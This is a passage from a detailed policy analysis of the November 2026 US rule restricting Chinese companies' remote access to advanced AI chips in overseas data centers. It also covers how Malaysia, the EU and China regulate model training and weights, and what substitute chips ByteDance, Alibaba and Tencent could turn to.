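Once a developer publishes a model's weights, neither it nor anyone else can control them. ByteDance can close the account of somebody who misuses a model on its own servers, but it can't recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. A weapons laboratory can get a published model just as easily whether it was trained in Johor, Shenzhen or California. By publishing, ByteDance also gives up some of its commercial advantage, since competitors can run the same model. American companies and agencies can study it too, which they can't do with a closed model in Beijing.

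### What host countries regulate

Malaysia regulates the movement of chips much more closely than the movement of models. The trade ministry (MITI) announced the permit requirement for chips in *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), which relies on a provision for goods that aren't on the country's list of strategic items. Under that provision, anyone who knows or reasonably suspects that such goods will be misused must notify the authorities at least 30 days before exporting them. Under MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller*, the exporter compares the product with technical specifications and emails a form to the ministry's trade secretariat, which decides whether a permit is needed.

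The specifications in this procedure describe chips, so a ByteDance engineer who sends a file of model weights to Beijing doesn't have to file anything under it. Malaysia's strategic trade law also covers some technology that people send electronically, so the government might be able to act if it learned about the transfer and knew that the model was for a weapons program.

Malaysia's proposed AI Governance Bill would cover AI systems throughout their lifecycle and the companies that develop and deploy them, according to The Star's *AI ecosystem to get new legal framework* (2026). This could include training. The Star's *Gobind* (2026) reported in October that the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, expected to introduce the bill early in 2027, with stricter testing and human oversight for high-risk systems.

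Gobind's later remarks suggest that the government is thinking mainly about users in Malaysia. Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026) reports that he told parliament about children becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots and about a system for reporting AI incidents. Malaysia is also setting up an AI safety institute to test systems and develop standards. It could examine a model trained in Johor if the law gave it access, but nothing Gobind described would stop the developer from taking the model home.

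Japan, where Tencent has reportedly used chips in Osaka, passed an AI law in May 2025. The law sets out principles and asks companies to cooperate with the government, but it imposes no fines and doesn't require developers to get permission before training a model.

### Selling the model in Europe

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based or trained the model. If ByteDance put the Johor model into an app for Europeans, it would have to document how it trained and tested the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. It would also need a representative in the EU.

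The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of the American threshold, and a training run on the Johor cluster would pass it in about four days. The provider of such a model must test it for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights against theft. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold, so a company planning to sell in Europe may have to give notice before training ends.

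The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also require the provider to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. These powers let it control the model's use in Europe even if the model was trained in Malaysia. Publishing the weights wouldn't change this, because the Act's exemptions for open models don't apply to those with systemic risk.

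But the EU's authority depends on the model reaching the European market. If ByteDance offered it only to users in China, the Commission could not regulate it. The Act also excludes AI systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes.

### Bringing the model into China

China's main rules for chatbots likewise depend on where the users are. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities before launch. ByteDance would have to do this if it put the Johor model into Doubao, just as it would for a model trained in Beijing. The rules don't apply if a company only develops a model, uses it internally, or offers it only to users abroad.

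This gives Beijing a great deal of control over how models are used, especially over what chatbots tell the Chinese public. It doesn't address the American concern that China's army could use Chinese models, since Beijing has no reason to prevent that.

Chinese technology export rules apply in the opposite direction to 4E091, requiring companies to get permission before sending listed technologies out of China. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added personalized recommendation based on data analysis and some kinds of interactive AI to the list. ByteDance might therefore need a license to send certain code from Beijing to Johor, though it is unclear whether these entries cover ordinary code for training a language model. Bringing finished weights back to China counts as importing technology, which China generally allows.

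### Where the rules overlap and where none applies

| What ByteDance does | Malaysia | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains the model in Johor | No law on training yet | The operator needs a license for the chips | Notice, if ByteDance plans to sell there | Limits on some code and personal data sent abroad |
| Copies the weights to Beijing | No permit for ordinary commercial models | No license since the removal of 4E091 | No rule | Import generally free |
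| Offers it to the Chinese public | No authority | No authority over the model | No authority | Assessment and registration |
| Uses it privately in China | No authority | No authority over the model | No authority | No registration |
| Sells it to Europeans | No authority | No authority over the model | AI Act | Possible technology export license |
| Publishes the weights | No law yet | Export rules generally don't apply | AI Act, if it offers the model there | Possible technology export license |

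If ByteDance trained the model in Johor and sold it in Europe, four governments would have some authority over different parts of the work. But ByteDance could copy the model to China and use it there privately, or give it to a state laboratory, without approval from any government outside China (second and fourth rows). The chip restrictions are meant to prevent military and intelligence uses, which are the ones most likely to happen in private.

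### Models trained inside China

Defenders of renting chips abroad to Chinese companies can reply that a model trained in China escapes foreign control just as fully. Its weights are in the country from the start, no foreign operator can switch off the chips, and the EU's rules apply only if the developer sells in the EU. On this view, the rented chips in Johor give people outside China their only leverage, which they would lose if ByteDance were barred from using them.

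The reply is correct about the weights and largely correct about use. Even 4E091 would have had little effect on a model that stayed in China. It covered closed models trained there on Nvidia chips, but a company with both its chips and its users in China never has to send the weights across a border. Training in Johor creates a border crossing that a government could regulate, although none currently does.

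Defenders who argue that renting preserves leverage through control over the chips are assuming that Chinese companies have good enough alternatives at home. If ByteDance could train the same model at home, the lease in Johor gives the operator, Malaysia and Washington a chance to interrupt work that would otherwise be out of their reach. If it couldn't, refusing the lease would prevent or delay the model, which is more control than anyone would have over a training run already under way.

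An operator or the US government would keep some leverage after training, because either could cut off access to the chips that run the model for ByteDance's foreign customers. ByteDance's apps in Southeast Asia would then become slower or lose features, which would cost the company money. The cutoff would not affect Doubao's users in China or a Chinese military laboratory with its own copy of the model.

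## What the November 2026 US rule does to existing data centers

Aolani, which rents Nvidia chips to ByteDance in Malaysia, has until 17 February 2027 to get a US license for that business. If it continues without one, it risks losing its supply of new chips. Datasection faces the same deadline in Osaka if Tencent uses its chips there. The new rule does not require a license for an American company that rents the same chips to ByteDance or Tencent in Texas.

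This difference exists because US law still controls moving chips, not renting them. The November 2026 rule makes remote use by a Chinese company a reason to require a license when chips move abroad or change hands there. It doesn't apply to chips that an American operator installs in Texas, because those chips stay in the United States.

### How the rule came about

The Commerce Department had drafted part of this rule before. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported on a draft that would have restricted AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand, but the department did not issue it at the time. In August 2026, after the accusations against Moonshot, BIS's enforcement arm began reviewing where Chinese firms used Nvidia chips remotely.

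In November, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his relationship with Alice Huang, who had led Megaspeed. BIS released the rule a few days later. The Megaspeed scandal may have hastened the rule, but the 2025 draft and the August review show that officials were already working on the problem.

Reports about Jensen Huang's position differ because it changed twice in two weeks. Days before he was reinstated, Nvidia's chair said the board "does not intend" to bring him back, according to *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026). President Trump called for Huang's return on 22 November, and the board reinstated him as president, chief executive and director the next day. According to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026), Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, but that Nvidia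 should keep investigating its own compliance with export controls. Nvidia says its independent directors will still complete their investigation into the reported foreign intelligence effort against Huang, and that it is hiring for a new post of chief compliance officer.

BIS acknowledged that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and told the agency to issue it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The rule is just as binding as one BIS wrote itself, because BIS issued it. But BIS's licensing staff now have to interpret a text that other people wrote, and several parts of it are unclear.

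### What needs a license

The restriction on remote access is in a new section of the Export Administration Regulations, § 744.24. A company needs a license under it if all of the following are true:

1. The goods are advanced AI chips, servers that contain them, or related software and technology. High-bandwidth memory sold separately doesn't count.
2. The company is exporting the goods from the United States, sending them from one foreign country to another, or transferring them within a foreign country.
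3. The company has "knowledge" that the goods will go into a data center that provides computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country in Group D:5.
4. That computing power exceeds 12 million TPP.
5. The computing is not for a commercial recommender system.

"Knowledge" has the same broad meaning as elsewhere in the regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security also expects exporters and data centers to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. In 2025, Datasection gave a vague description of its client. A supplier that accepted a description that vague now, without asking for the client's name, would be taking a serious risk.

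The rule is less clear about whose computing power counts toward the 12 million. Suppose an operator rents 200 B200s to Alibaba and another 200 to Tencent. Each contract is for 7.2 million TPP, but together they come to 14.4 million. The preamble refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another, so it doesn't settle whether to add the two contracts together, though a cautious operator would.

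An operator can't escape the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among connected buildings, because the rule counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they sell to Chinese customers from the rest. Almost any two data centers can exchange data, so the rule's reach depends largely on how closely sites have to work together before BIS treats them as one. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting to BIS on both the threshold and the method of adding up sites. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

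The rule also covers chips that arrived for a permitted purpose if their use later changes, even if the chips stay in the same racks. If a Malaysian operator bought 1,000 B200s to serve local banks and later wanted to rent them to Alibaba, it would need a license first, even if it had bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. Before November, an operator could have argued that it was only selling a service.

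US export law often doesn't cover foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of American parts. According to Morrison Foerster, companies can't use that exemption here if they know about the prohibited use, so an American chip remains covered even inside a server assembled abroad.

BIS will review applications case by case, with no presumption of approval or denial. ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary would still face a presumption of denial if it applied to buy the same chips, even outside China. On paper, ByteDance now has a better chance of leasing B200s in Malaysia than of buying them. But the preamble describes the restrictions as meant to "undermine" Chinese companies' access to large amounts of American computing power, so operators have little reason to expect easy approval.

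### The license for five countries

Under a separate requirement, advanced chips sent to or transferred within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now generally need a license, whoever will use them. BIS imposed this requirement because it considers the risk of diversion to China higher than normal in these countries. The 12 million TPP threshold doesn't apply, so a Malaysian bank that wants a few B200 servers for its own staff is covered even if it has no Chinese customers or owners.

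Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt as long as the supplier files reports, which Stan says are monthly. Some shipments already in transit also have a 30-day grace period.

The Commerce Secretary may add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, so an operator that moves a project from Johor to an unlisted country can't be sure that country will stay unlisted. The preamble also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status in the US export control system.

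### How much computing fits under the threshold

Dividing the threshold by the TPP of each chip gives the size of cluster that a Chinese customer can still rent without a license under § 744.24:

H100: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

B200: 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 chips

Four of the 72-chip racks planned for ByteDance in Malaysia would together stay under the threshold, but five would exceed it. The plan's 36,000 B200s total about 1.3 billion TPP, 108 times the threshold.

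The threshold also limits how large a model a customer could train. For H100s and B200s, TPP is 16 times the chip's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, measured in trillions of operations per second. A cluster of either chip at the threshold can therefore perform 750,000 trillion such operations per second at its peak. If it achieves 35 percent of that for 90 days, its training compute is:

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

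That is about two-thirds of the compute used to train Kimi K2, Moonshot's 2025 model, so a customer could train a similar model in a little over four months. Training Kimi K3 would take at least 14 months if Moonshot used as much text for it as for K2. A training run of the size Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4 would take 60 years. Under the rule, a customer could therefore still train a model that was strong in 2025, but not a frontier model from scratch.

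A cluster this small can still run experiments, adapt a finished model or produce attempts for reinforcement learning. It could also answer users. With a model of 100 billion active weights and chips running at 10 percent of their peak speed, it would process about 32 billion tokens a day. That is enough for about three million people using 10,000 tokens each, if demand were spread evenly over the day.

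### Aolani, Datasection and Oracle

| Deployment | Stage | Size relative to threshold | License for the Chinese customer | License for the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance at Aolani, Malaysia: 36,000 B200s | Planned; delivery unconfirmed | 108 times | Yes | Yes |
| ByteDance at Nscale, Norway: 2,304 B200s | Contracted; reportedly in use | 7 times | Yes | No |
| Tencent at Datasection, Japan and Australia: up to 15,000 Blackwells | Contracted; some reportedly in use | Up to 45 times, if all are B200s | Yes | No |
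| Tencent at Oracle, Southeast Asia: about 100,000 chips | Reportedly signed; delivery unconfirmed | 132 times, if all are H100s | Yes | No, if the supplier files reports |
| Any Chinese company at an American operator in the United States | Hypothetical | Any size | No | No |

The table assumes that the chips do more than run recommender systems.

Aolani needs a license even if none of the planned B200s has arrived, because it has leased H100s to ByteDance since 2025. If ByteDance uses 2,500 of them, they total about 40 million TPP. Aolani has until the February deadline for these chips. The supplier needs approval before shipping any new rack meant for ByteDance, both because of the tenant and because the rack is going to Malaysia. If an Indonesian bank replaced ByteDance, the supplier would still need approval because of the destination.

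Aolani's next 22,000 chips, due in early 2027, are meant for Malaysia and the Philippines. The Philippines is not one of the five listed countries, so Aolani could serve non-Chinese customers there without the country license. The restriction on Chinese tenants would apply in both countries.

Japan and Australia aren't on the list either, so Datasection's position depends on its customer. Tencent reportedly rents through a third party, but the rule covers indirect access, and the intermediary makes no difference if Datasection or its supplier knows who will use the chips. If the chips were B200s, even a tenth of the 15,000 would be more than four times the threshold. The 90-day deadline applies to services that Datasection was already providing, while a server shipped for Tencent after 19 November needed a license first. Reports conflict on how many chips were already running in Osaka, which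 affects how many fall under each requirement.

Datasection, a Japanese company, plans a cluster near Bangkok for a customer based in the United States. Thailand is on the list, but Morrison Foerster writes that the exemption covers American "ultimate consignees or end users", so the shipment may qualify if the customer counts as the end user. If BIS accepts that an American tenant is the end user of chips that Datasection owns, it would be hard to deny that ByteDance is the end user of Aolani's chips.

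Oracle is American, so it can bring chips into Malaysia or Indonesia without the country license if the supplier files the reports. It still needs a license under § 744.24 to rent Tencent more than 12 million TPP of chips there. If the chips Oracle rented to Tencent were in Texas, there would be no export, reexport or foreign transfer. The older restrictions on helping with certain weapons and with military intelligence would still apply, but an ordinary commercial training run would not require a license.

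That is a large gap in a rule meant to limit access to computing power. Some Chinese companies would hesitate to use it, because US authorities can obtain information from American providers much more easily than from Malaysian ones. American cloud companies may also hesitate under congressional scrutiny. But a company that cared more about chips than secrecy could lawfully train an ordinary commercial model in the United States on a scale that now needs a license in Johor.

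### Clusters that also rank videos

The exemption for recommender systems matters most to ByteDance, which can run TikTok's recommendations and its own chatbots and video generators on the same chips. The exemption depends on how the chips are used, not on the customer's industry, so ByteDance's other work isn't exempt just because ByteDance is a social media company.

The preamble doesn't explain how BIS would treat a cluster with several uses. BIS could exempt only data centers used solely for recommendations, or it could ignore the chips used for recommendations and count the rest toward the threshold. Even under the second, more generous approach, ByteDance could use only 333 of the 36,000 B200s in its planned Malaysian cluster for other work, so 99 percent would have to run recommender systems.

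After the Wall Street Journal's story in March, Aolani and its suppliers can hardly claim not to know that ByteDance may use the cluster for AI research and development, unless they have a convincing reason to believe that ByteDance has changed its plans.

A company can also use the same chips for different work at different hours. Suppose ByteDance ranks videos on 10,000 chips during the day and trains a language model on them at night. The night work is not exempt, and switching the chips to it seems to require a license. But Aolani may not be able to detect the switch, because training a recommender system looks much like training a language model. BIS could make a license conditional on usage records that ByteDance and Aolani both certify, but it could not impose that condition on an operator relying on the exemption, who has no license.

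The exemption's scope is also uncertain. A system that picks the next video is clearly a recommender system, but a chatbot that answers questions about products and then recommends one is partly a recommender system, and its language model could be used for many other things.

The change may still have relatively little effect on data centers that mainly serve shops and social media. Industry sources told Mustaffa that the effects in Malaysia may therefore be uneven. But the preamble ties the exemption to the restriction on remote access. It doesn't mention the exemption in connection with the license for the five countries, and it leaves in place the older requirement for buyers with Chinese parent companies, so ByteDance can't use the exemption to buy B200s for TikTok's project in Thailand.

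### The February deadline

Operators that already served Chinese companies above the threshold must "obtain" a license, not just apply for one, within 90 days of 19 November to continue. The regulations generally give the government up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, and that period can pause while BIS waits for more information. An operator that applied in December could therefore miss the deadline through no fault of its own. It could avoid the problem by cutting its Chinese customers' use below 12 million TPP, but for Aolani that would mean giving up almost all of its business with ByteDance.

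The penalty is vague. According to the preamble, an operator without a license will "face future export restrictions". That wording does not explicitly make continuing the service a violation or require the operator to switch off its servers on 17 February. BIS could refuse the operator more chips or add it to the Entity List. That would be enough to deter a company that plans to grow, but it might not deter one that already has all the chips it needs and expects to rent them out for another four years.

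Applying for a license could also expose an operator to legal trouble over past deployments. The preamble is ambiguous about whether the old license requirement already covered chips that an operator bought for a Chinese tenant. If it did, some earlier deployments were illegal without a license, and an operator that describes its long-standing service to ByteDance in an application may be providing evidence against itself.

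That reading fits the history poorly. It conflicts with the 2009 letter, and the narrow warning of May 2025 would have made little sense if every large cluster for a Chinese tenant already needed a license. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* also treats the restriction as new. Still, an operator with a dedicated lease faces more risk than one that rented out machines by the hour.

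### Whether BIS may license a service

BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it control goods, software and technology when they are exported, shipped between foreign countries, or transferred within a foreign country. BIS may also restrict Americans' support for certain weapons and for foreign military intelligence. The act doesn't expressly mention remote access to a computer.

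BIS has a strong case for applying the rule to new shipments. It has long required licenses for goods based on what the recipient will do with them, and § 744.24 adds computing for Chinese companies to the uses that require one. Its position is also reasonable when an operator turns existing chips over to a Chinese customer, because that change can count as a transfer.

The case is weakest for services that began before the rule. If ByteDance has been using the same H100s since February 2025, the chips have not moved and their use has not changed. A license to continue would in effect be a license for the service. This may explain why the rule relies on the threat of future export restrictions instead of plainly banning the service. BIS can deny Aolani more chips even if it lacks the power to order Aolani to stop renting out the ones it owns.

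The Remote Access Security Act would remove most of the doubt and let BIS close the gap for data centers in the United States. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. In early December, Congress was also considering stricter chip controls in its annual defense bill. An operator could argue that the pending act suggests BIS lacks the power today. BIS could answer that Congress often spells out powers an agency already has, and that § 744.24 controls chips in any case.

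A court may never decide the question. The 2018 act exempts BIS's export controls from most of the usual grounds for challenging a federal regulation, so an operator would have to show that BIS had exceeded its legal authority or violated the Constitution. The operator would also be suing the agency that decides whether it can get more chips. Most operators would probably rather apply for a license or find other customers.

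### Shipments, blacklists and host governments

Nvidia's first reported response went further than the rule. The company told manufacturers to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report of 26 November summarized in Business Standard's *Nvidia halts shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026). Dell and Supermicro, two large server makers, told buyers there that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship. Three people familiar with the matter did not make clear whether the halt would end once the companies had worked out how to comply.

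The halt doesn't affect chips already running. But while it lasts, a license may be of little use to an operator that needs new servers in those countries. The halt also hurts buyers with no Chinese customers, who could have applied for a license and perhaps received one.

After the rule, BIS put Megaspeed, Alibaba's subsidiary Apex and five related companies on the Entity List. Malaysia's trade ministry then had the country's investment agency tell data centers not to host the seven companies, lease space to them or provide services to them. This order goes further in one respect than the US listing, which mainly restricts the supply of goods and technology. It could end Alibaba's use of the chips that Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix reportedly ran in Johor, whatever BIS decides about licenses.

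Malaysia has been more reluctant to accuse other tenants. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said the government had received no evidence that data center tenants had illegally re-exported chips, and wanted to see shipping documents before acting. "We cannot simply accuse," he said, according to AsiaOne. He also asked Washington to explain how the rule applies to data centers that provide services to third parties, which is Aolani's business. Alhadjri and Zain (2026) report in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* that customs and enforcement agencies will help examine past shipments.

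The Straits Times reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim raised Malaysia's concerns with Trump at a meeting in Manila, and also with Secretary of State Marco Rubio and trade representative Jamieson Greer. The conditions Anwar described to parliament afterwards concerned foreign investment and chips made in Malaysia, and did not include an exception for Chinese companies that rent computing in Malaysia.

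Lenders have also reacted to the rule. Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy in Johor, told Mustaffa that projects that depend heavily on Chinese customers, or have no clear way to comply, could struggle to find funding. A former manager of a Malaysian data center project thought that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". He explained that operators had reserved large amounts of electricity, half of it for Chinese clients. His estimate is one person's guess about contracted capacity that hasn't been built, so it is weak evidence of how many running chips Chinese companies will lose.

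Beijing objected the day after BIS released the rule. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said it would take countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Both ministries accused Washington of departing from understandings between the two countries, which the commerce ministry said their leaders had reached. Neither ministry named a specific countermeasure, which leaves Beijing room to bargain over how BIS applies the rule before retaliating.

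The licenses are one thing to bargain over. BIS generally keeps applications confidential, so outsiders may not learn how many operators have applied, or what BIS has told them, unless a company announces it. Aolani is private and can keep quiet, but Datasection is listed in Tokyo, so its investors may be among the first to find out whether an operator can keep a large Chinese customer.

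## Whether losing access would hold the companies back

If BIS refuses Aolani a license, ByteDance will have to replace its Malaysian chips or do without them. Supporters of the November rule expect that to slow the company down, while Nvidia warns that Chinese chipmakers will supply the replacements. As of December 2026, the available substitutes are mostly slower or scarcer than rented Blackwells, so the three companies would probably lose some months of training progress. A stock of H200s in Hong Kong could make up for the loss, but Beijing has kept most of it out of the mainland.

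### How much of the computing lies abroad

Nobody has published the share of ByteDance's, Alibaba's or Tencent's computing that is outside China. King writes that if cloud providers track how much computing Chinese customers rent, they don't share the figure with the public or, as far as King knows, with the US government.

The closest estimate covers all of China rather than the three companies. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) cites an Institute for Progress estimate that computing rented abroad makes up 23 percent of China's total computing in 2026 and could reach 32 percent by 2027. About two-thirds of the rental demand goes to Southeast Asia, so the region would supply about 15 percent of China's total in 2026.

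A company that loses 23 percent of its computing has to expand the rest by 30 percent to get back to where it was. If its computing at home doubles every year, that takes:

12 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.77) ≈ 4.5 months

A company with 32 percent of its computing capacity abroad would need 6.7 months to replace it if its remaining capacity doubled every year. The delay in training could be longer, because the rented chips include the best ones the companies can use and Chinese factories may not be able to support that growth. It could be shorter if a company moves less demanding work off its best chips at home.

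The share of ByteDance's overall capacity that is abroad is probably below the national average, since its known capacity in Malaysia is tiny compared with what it leases in China. But most of its Blackwells may well be abroad. No similar comparison is possible for Alibaba or Tencent.

### Chinese accelerators

Huawei is the leading Chinese maker of AI chips. According to *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, a page from the venture capital firm Wing, the supply of Chinese-made memory limits Huawei to about 250,000 to 300,000 chips of the 910C class in 2026. The 910C joins two processors in one package and has about 80 percent of an H100's peak speed at 16 bits, so a year's output equals 200,000 to 240,000 H100s on paper. To match the 36,000 B200s planned for Malaysia, ByteDance would need about 105,000 of these chips, more than a third of what Huawei can make that year, and other Chinese developers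 want them too.

Other Chinese chips are further behind. Garcia Herrero estimates that Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 perform 55 to 75 percent below the H100. Matching the Malaysian cluster would take 180,000 to 330,000 of them. Training gets harder with more chips, since they all have to exchange results and a single failure can interrupt the run.

More money from ByteDance wouldn't quickly fix the shortage. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds the processor data fast enough to keep it working. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, the figure could be around 1 percent by 2028. Wing thinks that SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, can make enough processors for Huawei and that only the memory supply limits Huawei's output. Garcia Herrero is less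 optimistic about SMIC, because AI chips compete with phone and car chips for its limited capacity.

The shortage weakens Nvidia's argument that restrictions strengthen its Chinese rivals, at least for the next year or two. While memory limits Huawei's output, an extra order from ByteDance mostly changes who gets the chips. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) expected the tighter rules to reduce access in the short term and give Beijing more reason to speed up work on its own chips, though it already had plenty of reason to do so.

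Chinese companies will use domestic chips despite the drawbacks. A senior industry insider told Yicai Global that China would build new computing centers with domestic servers in 2027, even if that meant slower progress and lower returns, because no large internet company dares to fall behind. Meituan's LongCat 2.0 shows that a developer can train a large model on Chinese chips, though not how much longer the work took.

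### H200s held up in Hong Kong

The H200 would be a much better replacement. The January 2026 licensing policy (Federal Register, 2026) lets Nvidia sell China up to half as many H200s as it ships to US customers. The US government approved about ten Chinese buyers, including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

Few of the chips arrived. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 in the summer, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), gives the same number for each of several large, unnamed internet companies, which may include Alibaba.

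Ten thousand H200s running at 35 percent of their peak could perform 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. That is about an eighth of what the planned Malaysian cluster could do, but more than twice the rough estimate for Kimi K3.

Beijing is the main obstacle to bringing H200s into mainland China. Two people told Reuters in early November that about 600,000 of the chips were in storage in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter the mainland. China's National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, decides on each purchase separately. The Financial Times reported allowances of up to 100,000 chips per company, but regulators wanted most of them to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them. An eight-chip H200 server draws around 10 kilowatts, so 100,000 chips need about 125 megawatts, not counting cooling.

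The Information reported in July that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 H200 chips in total. Officials wanted companies to train models on the H200s and use Chinese chips for inference.

If Beijing changed its mind, the companies could gain far more computing power than they stand to lose. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong match 600,000 H100s in peak speed, while the highest count of the three companies' chips abroad is equivalent to 387,000 H100s. A full allowance of 100,000 H200s would give ByteDance more 16-bit computing power than its 36,000 planned B200s. The damage from the American rule therefore depends partly on how much Beijing is willing to give up for independence from Nvidia.

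Nvidia also has to be willing to sell. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At about $30,000 per chip, roughly what Megaspeed paid, that is about 80,000 chips. On 17 November Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping the licensed chips, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress didn't explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. The chips already in Hong Kong might still cross the border if their licenses allow it.

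### Weaker cards and smuggled servers

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weak enough to comply with the export rules. At list prices, the orders exceed $35 billion, or 14 times the expected cost of the Malaysian hardware. Such cards usually lack Nvidia's fast direct link between chips, so they are much better for inference than for training large models. They could help with training indirectly by taking over inference from H100s and H200s. Reuters reported the orders in October but didn't say how many cards had arrived.

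Smugglers have supplied better chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. At the 2.1 kilowatts per chip implied by Aolani's plans, that would be about 700,000 chips.

Part of their evidence is that China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending there. This gap alone proves little, because Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. Any server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore widens the gap, including ordinary ones that need no license. The prices are more suspicious, because servers from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines.

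Smuggled chips are a poor substitute for the overseas data centers that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent use, and nothing in the trade data links the three companies to such chips. Buying them could jeopardize the US licenses all three want for other chips and the large loan ByteDance is raising through American banks. Smuggled chips are also expensive. By late October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier.

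### Rentals that remain possible

Chinese companies can still split inference across many rentals that are each below the licensing threshold. Twenty contracts for 333 B200s each could serve about 60 million people each using 10,000 tokens a day, if the model had 100 billion active parameters. The companies' foreign customers might therefore notice little change.

Data centers in the United States, which the November rule doesn't cover, are the largest legal alternative. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may even build their own there, because selling chips to a foreign company's American subsidiary isn't an export, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). But doing so would be a big political risk while Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act.

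Some operators that don't plan to expand may keep their Chinese tenants after the February deadline. But chips in a large cluster break down regularly, and these operators would have trouble getting replacements. Their lenders might also object. An operator that ignores the rule could keep ByteDance's existing chips running for a while, but it couldn't easily offer the next generation.

| Source of chips | Amount | H100 equivalents | Main obstacle |
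|---|---|---|---|
| The three companies' chips abroad, highest count | Various | 387,000 | Many may never have arrived |
| Huawei, 2026 output | 250,000–300,000 of the 910C class | 200,000–240,000 | Competition from other buyers |
| H200s delivered | About 10,000 each to ByteDance and Tencent | 20,000 | Beijing's limits |
| H200s in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | 600,000 | Beijing's approval |
| One rental below the threshold | 333 B200s | About 760 | Too small for frontier training |
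| RTX Pro 5500 cards | Over 3 million ordered | Unknown | Poorly suited to large training runs |

### The rush for capacity and Moonshot's forecast

Chinese companies acted in November as if foreign chips were hard to replace. Reuters reported on 12 November, a week before the rule took effect, that they were trying to rent Nvidia capacity abroad because they feared the scandal over Jensen Huang would lead to tighter restrictions. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) cites three people who said that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed whether to lock in capacity and that some companies had contacted operators about reserving it. Smaller laboratories were considering similar steps. Traders in China began stockpiling restricted chips.

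The Reuters report is good evidence that the companies valued the access, but weak evidence of how much they would suffer without it. Asking an operator about spare capacity takes almost no effort, and Reuters mentioned no signed contracts. A contract signed that week would also have extended access only briefly, since operators need a license by February to continue large rentals.

In the week of the announcement, Moonshot scrapped a $150 million agreement to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At late November's rental price of $7.19 an hour for a B300, $150 million would rent about 2,400 of them for a year, several times as many as the threshold allows.

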